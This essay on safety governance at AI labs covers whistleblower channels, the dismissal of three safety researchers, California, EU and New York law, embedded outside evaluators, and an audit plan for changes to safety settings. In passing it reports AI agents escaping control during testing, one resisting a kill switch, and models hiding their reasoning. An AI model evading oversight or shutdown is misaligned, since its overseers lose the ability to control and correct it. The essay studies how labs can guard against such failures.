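OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Staff can go to a manager, legal, human resources, or an anonymous hotline, and the policy preserves their right to contact regulators. Earlier that year, the company had faced criticism for buying employees' silence. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports Sam Altman's statement that in May OpenAI removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted.

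In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Later that year, Anthropic answered the *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies. It replied in the space for companies whose whistleblowing policy isn't public, and said it expected to share more soon.

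An advantage of OpenAI's approach was that a worried engineer, or her lawyer, could read the whole policy before deciding what to do. Anthropic's approach had a clearer public rule for complaints about the person who receives complaints. But a channel for reporting breaches of policy may not cover a dangerous change that followed every rule. The Future of Life Institute asks companies about this, and its list of possible topics includes credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy, and pressure to compromise safety standards.

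The survey's stricter timing options require a company to acknowledge a report within seven days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. Those deadlines would be reasonable for a complaint about a manager, but a loosened classifier could be live for the whole 90 days. Whoever receives a report about a live change should be able to restore the old setting while they investigate.

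Neither company's policy shows whether the channel works. A lab could publish how many reports it received, how long it took to answer them and how many led to a change. It could group the figures broadly enough to protect the people who made the reports.

### Treating honest mistakes differently from concealment

Suppose an engineer applying the hospitals' exemption pastes in the wrong list of accounts, and a furniture company has the exemption for two days before she notices. If she expects to lose her job over the mistake, she may correct the list without telling anyone. Nobody would then read the furniture company's conversations to see whether anyone had misused the exemption.

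The lab's response should therefore depend on what she knew and what she did afterwards, not on how much harm followed. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, called this a just culture in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). One useful test is whether a colleague with the same training and information could easily have done the same thing.

| What the engineer did | What the lab does |
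|---|---|
| Pasted the wrong list and reported it as soon as she noticed | Checks the affected conversations and fixes the form, with no discipline |
| Skipped a required test because it was slow, and admitted it | Finds out whether others skip it too, and disciplines her if she does it again |
| Pasted the wrong list, corrected it and tried to delete the log entry | Disciplines her, even if nobody misused the accounts |

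Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own errors to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes their names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. A lab should ask staff to report their errors within a day, because a wrong setting does harm for as long as it stays live.

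When staff are afraid to report mistakes that loosen the rules, those mistakes can last much longer. Suppose staff make 20 such mistakes a year, the lab fixes a reported mistake within a day, and an unreported one lasts 45 days on average, until a quarterly audit finds it. If staff report 18 of the 20, rules are looser than anyone approved for a total of 108 days. If they report only ten, the total is 460 days.

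Managers also have to be careful when interpreting the number of reports. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, compared hospital units in a 1996 paper and found higher recorded rates of drug errors where nurses felt able to discuss mistakes. She attributed this to those nurses being more willing to report errors. A manager who rewards the team with the fewest reports may therefore be rewarding staff for not reporting problems.

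### Two warnings about safety at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI faced public disputes over ignored warnings, a resignation and three dismissals. Only the dismissals raise the question of retaliation.

In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (*New York Times*), Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's AI went rogue. The employees worried that nobody was appropriately monitoring the newest models during testing. The reporters saw the messages and wrote that the executives ignored them. An AI-generated summary published with the article attributes this to release deadlines. According to the summary, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

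NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This supports the warning, although it doesn't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. Frenkel and colleagues give no indication that OpenAI punished the two employees. Their warning reached the right people, who apparently didn't have to answer it. A formal objection with a deadline for a written reply would have left a record of why the executives disagreed.

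David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, resigned after more than three years. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises his essay in *The Atlantic*. Robinson argued that OpenAI fixes problems only after they emerge, citing the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wanted labs to learn from experts in fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation. He thought he should have stayed to fight for this, but the pace of work had made it nearly impossible.

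OpenAI has defended the approach Robinson criticised. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders comparing AI with cars, which society made safer through better roads and seat-belt laws while people kept driving. The comparison is fair for harms small enough to learn from, but Robinson is concerned about failures that nobody can reverse. His resignation shows that a well-placed employee had lost confidence in the company, though the report of his essay contains no claim that anyone retaliated against him.

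### Three dismissals

Around the start of September 2026, the news site The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later, around the start of October, the company dismissed all three.

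Financial Express quotes OpenAI as saying that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI also referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

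The researchers deny leaking anything, and so does Greenblatt. The researchers told The Wall Street Journal they never received a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Korbak's job included working with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, one of whom was Greenblatt. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

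Wang said OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the email for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for her dismissal unclear.

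The timing fits either explanation. All three had pressed for more caution, and Balesni had argued against designs that hide a model's reasoning, the subject of the leak. But the investigation followed a real news story about one of the company's most closely guarded secrets, which a company can reasonably investigate. A court would want to know whether OpenAI would have dismissed the three if they had never raised a concern. Evidence of how it treated other employees who used Signal would help, but none is public. Outsiders also can't judge the seriousness of a breach that OpenAI hasn't described.

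Staff can become afraid even if there was no retaliation. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. If Wang's account is the only one her colleagues have heard, they may conclude that reporting a mistake leads to dismissal. OpenAI may have good privacy reasons for withholding the details, but those reasons don't help other staff decide whether to speak up.

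A lab can reduce this problem and still be able to dismiss staff who object. Before the lab dismisses anyone who has raised a safety concern in the past year, a director could examine the evidence and compare the case with similar ones. The lab should give the employee its reasons in writing. Rules for talking to outside investigators should name the approved apps and the people staff may contact, because the researchers' letter describes a period when the company was still working out its internal policies.

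### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework covering, among other things, their internal governance and how they protect unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

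The act doesn't regulate individual changes to classifier thresholds or system prompts. Such a change matters legally mainly if it breaks a promise in the developer's framework or modifies a model so substantially that the developer must publish a new report. A lab with a precise framework is therefore easier to hold to account, which gives labs a reason to be vague. In the document OpenAI wrote to comply with the act, the entry on insider threats covers screening and training for staff and contractors, monitoring for unusual activity, and closed environments for running models. An employee could get a badly judged loosening of deployment rules approved without breaching any of these measures.

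SB 53 also protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who can deal with it. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors of the reports every quarter.

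The act would probably protect the chemist on the safeguards team for reporting that someone had raised the chemical weapons threshold for everyone. It might not protect the support engineer who reported the same change, because managing that risk isn't her job. The act sets the bar for a catastrophic risk about as high as OpenAI's framework does, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, so turning off the cybersecurity filter for an evening might not count as one. The act doesn't protect contractors, such as those on Anthropic's feedback platforms. It also doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among the people staff may report to, which matters for anyone in Korbak's position. California's general labour law, however, protects any employee who tells the authorities about a suspected breach of the law.

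The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering individual settings. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for the most powerful models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

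That chapter gives filters on a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure. Its rule on updating model reports, which OpenAI's framework reflects, could also apply to a large enough cut in a classifier's detection rate. The rule wouldn't apply to a smaller cut, so the code leaves the company to deal with gradual cuts.

The code calls for background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights and for training in recognising insider threats. Under the code, companies should also let staff challenge decisions about risk, remind them of the whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliate against anyone who reports to the authorities. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also covered breaches of the AI Act, though this may not help an engineer in San Francisco much.

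New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it follows California's approach closely, so it too would apply to an individual setting mainly through the developer's own framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. It leaves whistleblower protection mainly to New York's general labour law, which has the advantage of covering former employees and independent contractors. A lab that operates in Illinois should check whether that state's SB 315 covers contractors and changes to individual safeguards, because it may differ from the California act.

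States can also challenge weak safeguards under general laws. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance, according to NPR. The state claims that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring, and that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major lab has identified, and that the company has worked constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

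### Evaluators inside the labs

After the Hugging Face attack, both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. In September, Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model, including whether its monitoring covers every place where people use the model. Someone who tests only the finished model can't find that out.

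Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in letting outsiders check its work. On October 15, it announced that six people from METR would get company computers, office space and access to internal tools. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with alignment colleagues. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and the company can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

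Even limited redactions can remove important evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers often can't check the evidence behind those conclusions.

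Critics also doubt that six people are enough. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of practice. He expects six researchers to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

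Another objection is that an evaluator may have financial ties to the lab. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter from evaluators who think nobody should assess a lab from the inside while doing other major business with it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes financial independence in its criteria. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the people who run the joint business would still have a reason to avoid offending a partner.

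OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will assess whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's alignment tests. The terms are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

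| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Selected researchers |
| Publication | No prior approval, limited redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | As for Apollo, and nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

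The restriction on contact with staff is the most serious for an employee with a concern. According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who approaches them without OpenAI's approval. An employee who wants to report a loosened safeguard in confidence therefore can't do so through Apollo. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, a critic of the programme, said the assessors also have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

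Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company shouldn't have the final say over much of what investigators may examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Transluce, one of the assessors, wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted the head of research at Apollo, another assessor, complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

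The terms are still better than some earlier ones. In June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo and Transluce can now say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce takes no payment. It will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can also complain directly to the committee.

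For deployment rules, the larger problem is what the assessors examine. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR could do such a check at Anthropic, since its remit includes the company's practices, but its November report was about how much AI speeds up research.

### A test plan for an auditor

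An audit of deployment rules should be easier to arrange than these assessments. The auditor needs to see settings, approvals and logs, but not how the model works, so the company has less reason to withhold evidence or redact the results.

Suppose a lab made 20,000 changes to safety-relevant settings last year, of which 18,800 were at level 0, 1,000 at level 1 and 200 at levels 2 and 3. The auditor could proceed as follows:

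1. **List the changes.** The auditor builds the list from version histories and server records, because a list of tickets would leave out every change that nobody filed.
2. **Choose which to examine.** She takes all 200 changes at levels 2 and 3, a random 100 from level 1 and a random 300 from level 0. The last group shows whether staff are filing loosened rules as harmless edits.
3. **Trace each change to its approval.** She checks that two authorised people other than the requester approved that exact version, and that the test results existed before they did. She also picks some approvals and looks for the change that followed, in case an engineer applied something broader.
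4. **Compare approved settings with running ones.** She chooses the servers and the moment without notice, and includes internal tools and contractor platforms.
5. **Inspect overrides and exemptions.** She matches each override with the notice that went to the board, and tries a harmless blocked question from accounts whose exemptions have expired. If the model answers, the exemption hasn't really ended.
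6. **Submit a test request.** With the board committee's agreement, an employee files a plausible request whose description doesn't match the edit. The software can't apply it, and the reviewers don't know when it is coming.

At half an hour for each of the 600 changes, tracing would take two people about four weeks. The random samples can give a good idea of how often staff skip the process, but not whether a rare abuse has happened:

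| Changes examined, with no failures | The auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If just under 1% of the 18,800 changes at level 0 were misfiled, that would still be nearly 190 changes. If only ten were misfiled, a random sample of 300 would have about a 15% chance of including any of them. The auditor should therefore compare all the running settings with the approved ones instead of relying on the sample, and examine every change to the most dangerous classifiers. If she finds a running setting that nobody approved, she should report it that day so that someone can restore the old one.

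She should also talk to the reviewers privately and ask each which changes they opposed during the year. If ten reviewers remember 15 objections and the records contain two, people are keeping their objections out of the records, and she needs to find out why. To do this she must be able to speak to any employee without telling the company whom she has chosen, so the terms OpenAI gave Apollo wouldn't be enough.

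Her public report should give the number of changes she examined and the number that failed each test, and list any requests for access that the lab refused.
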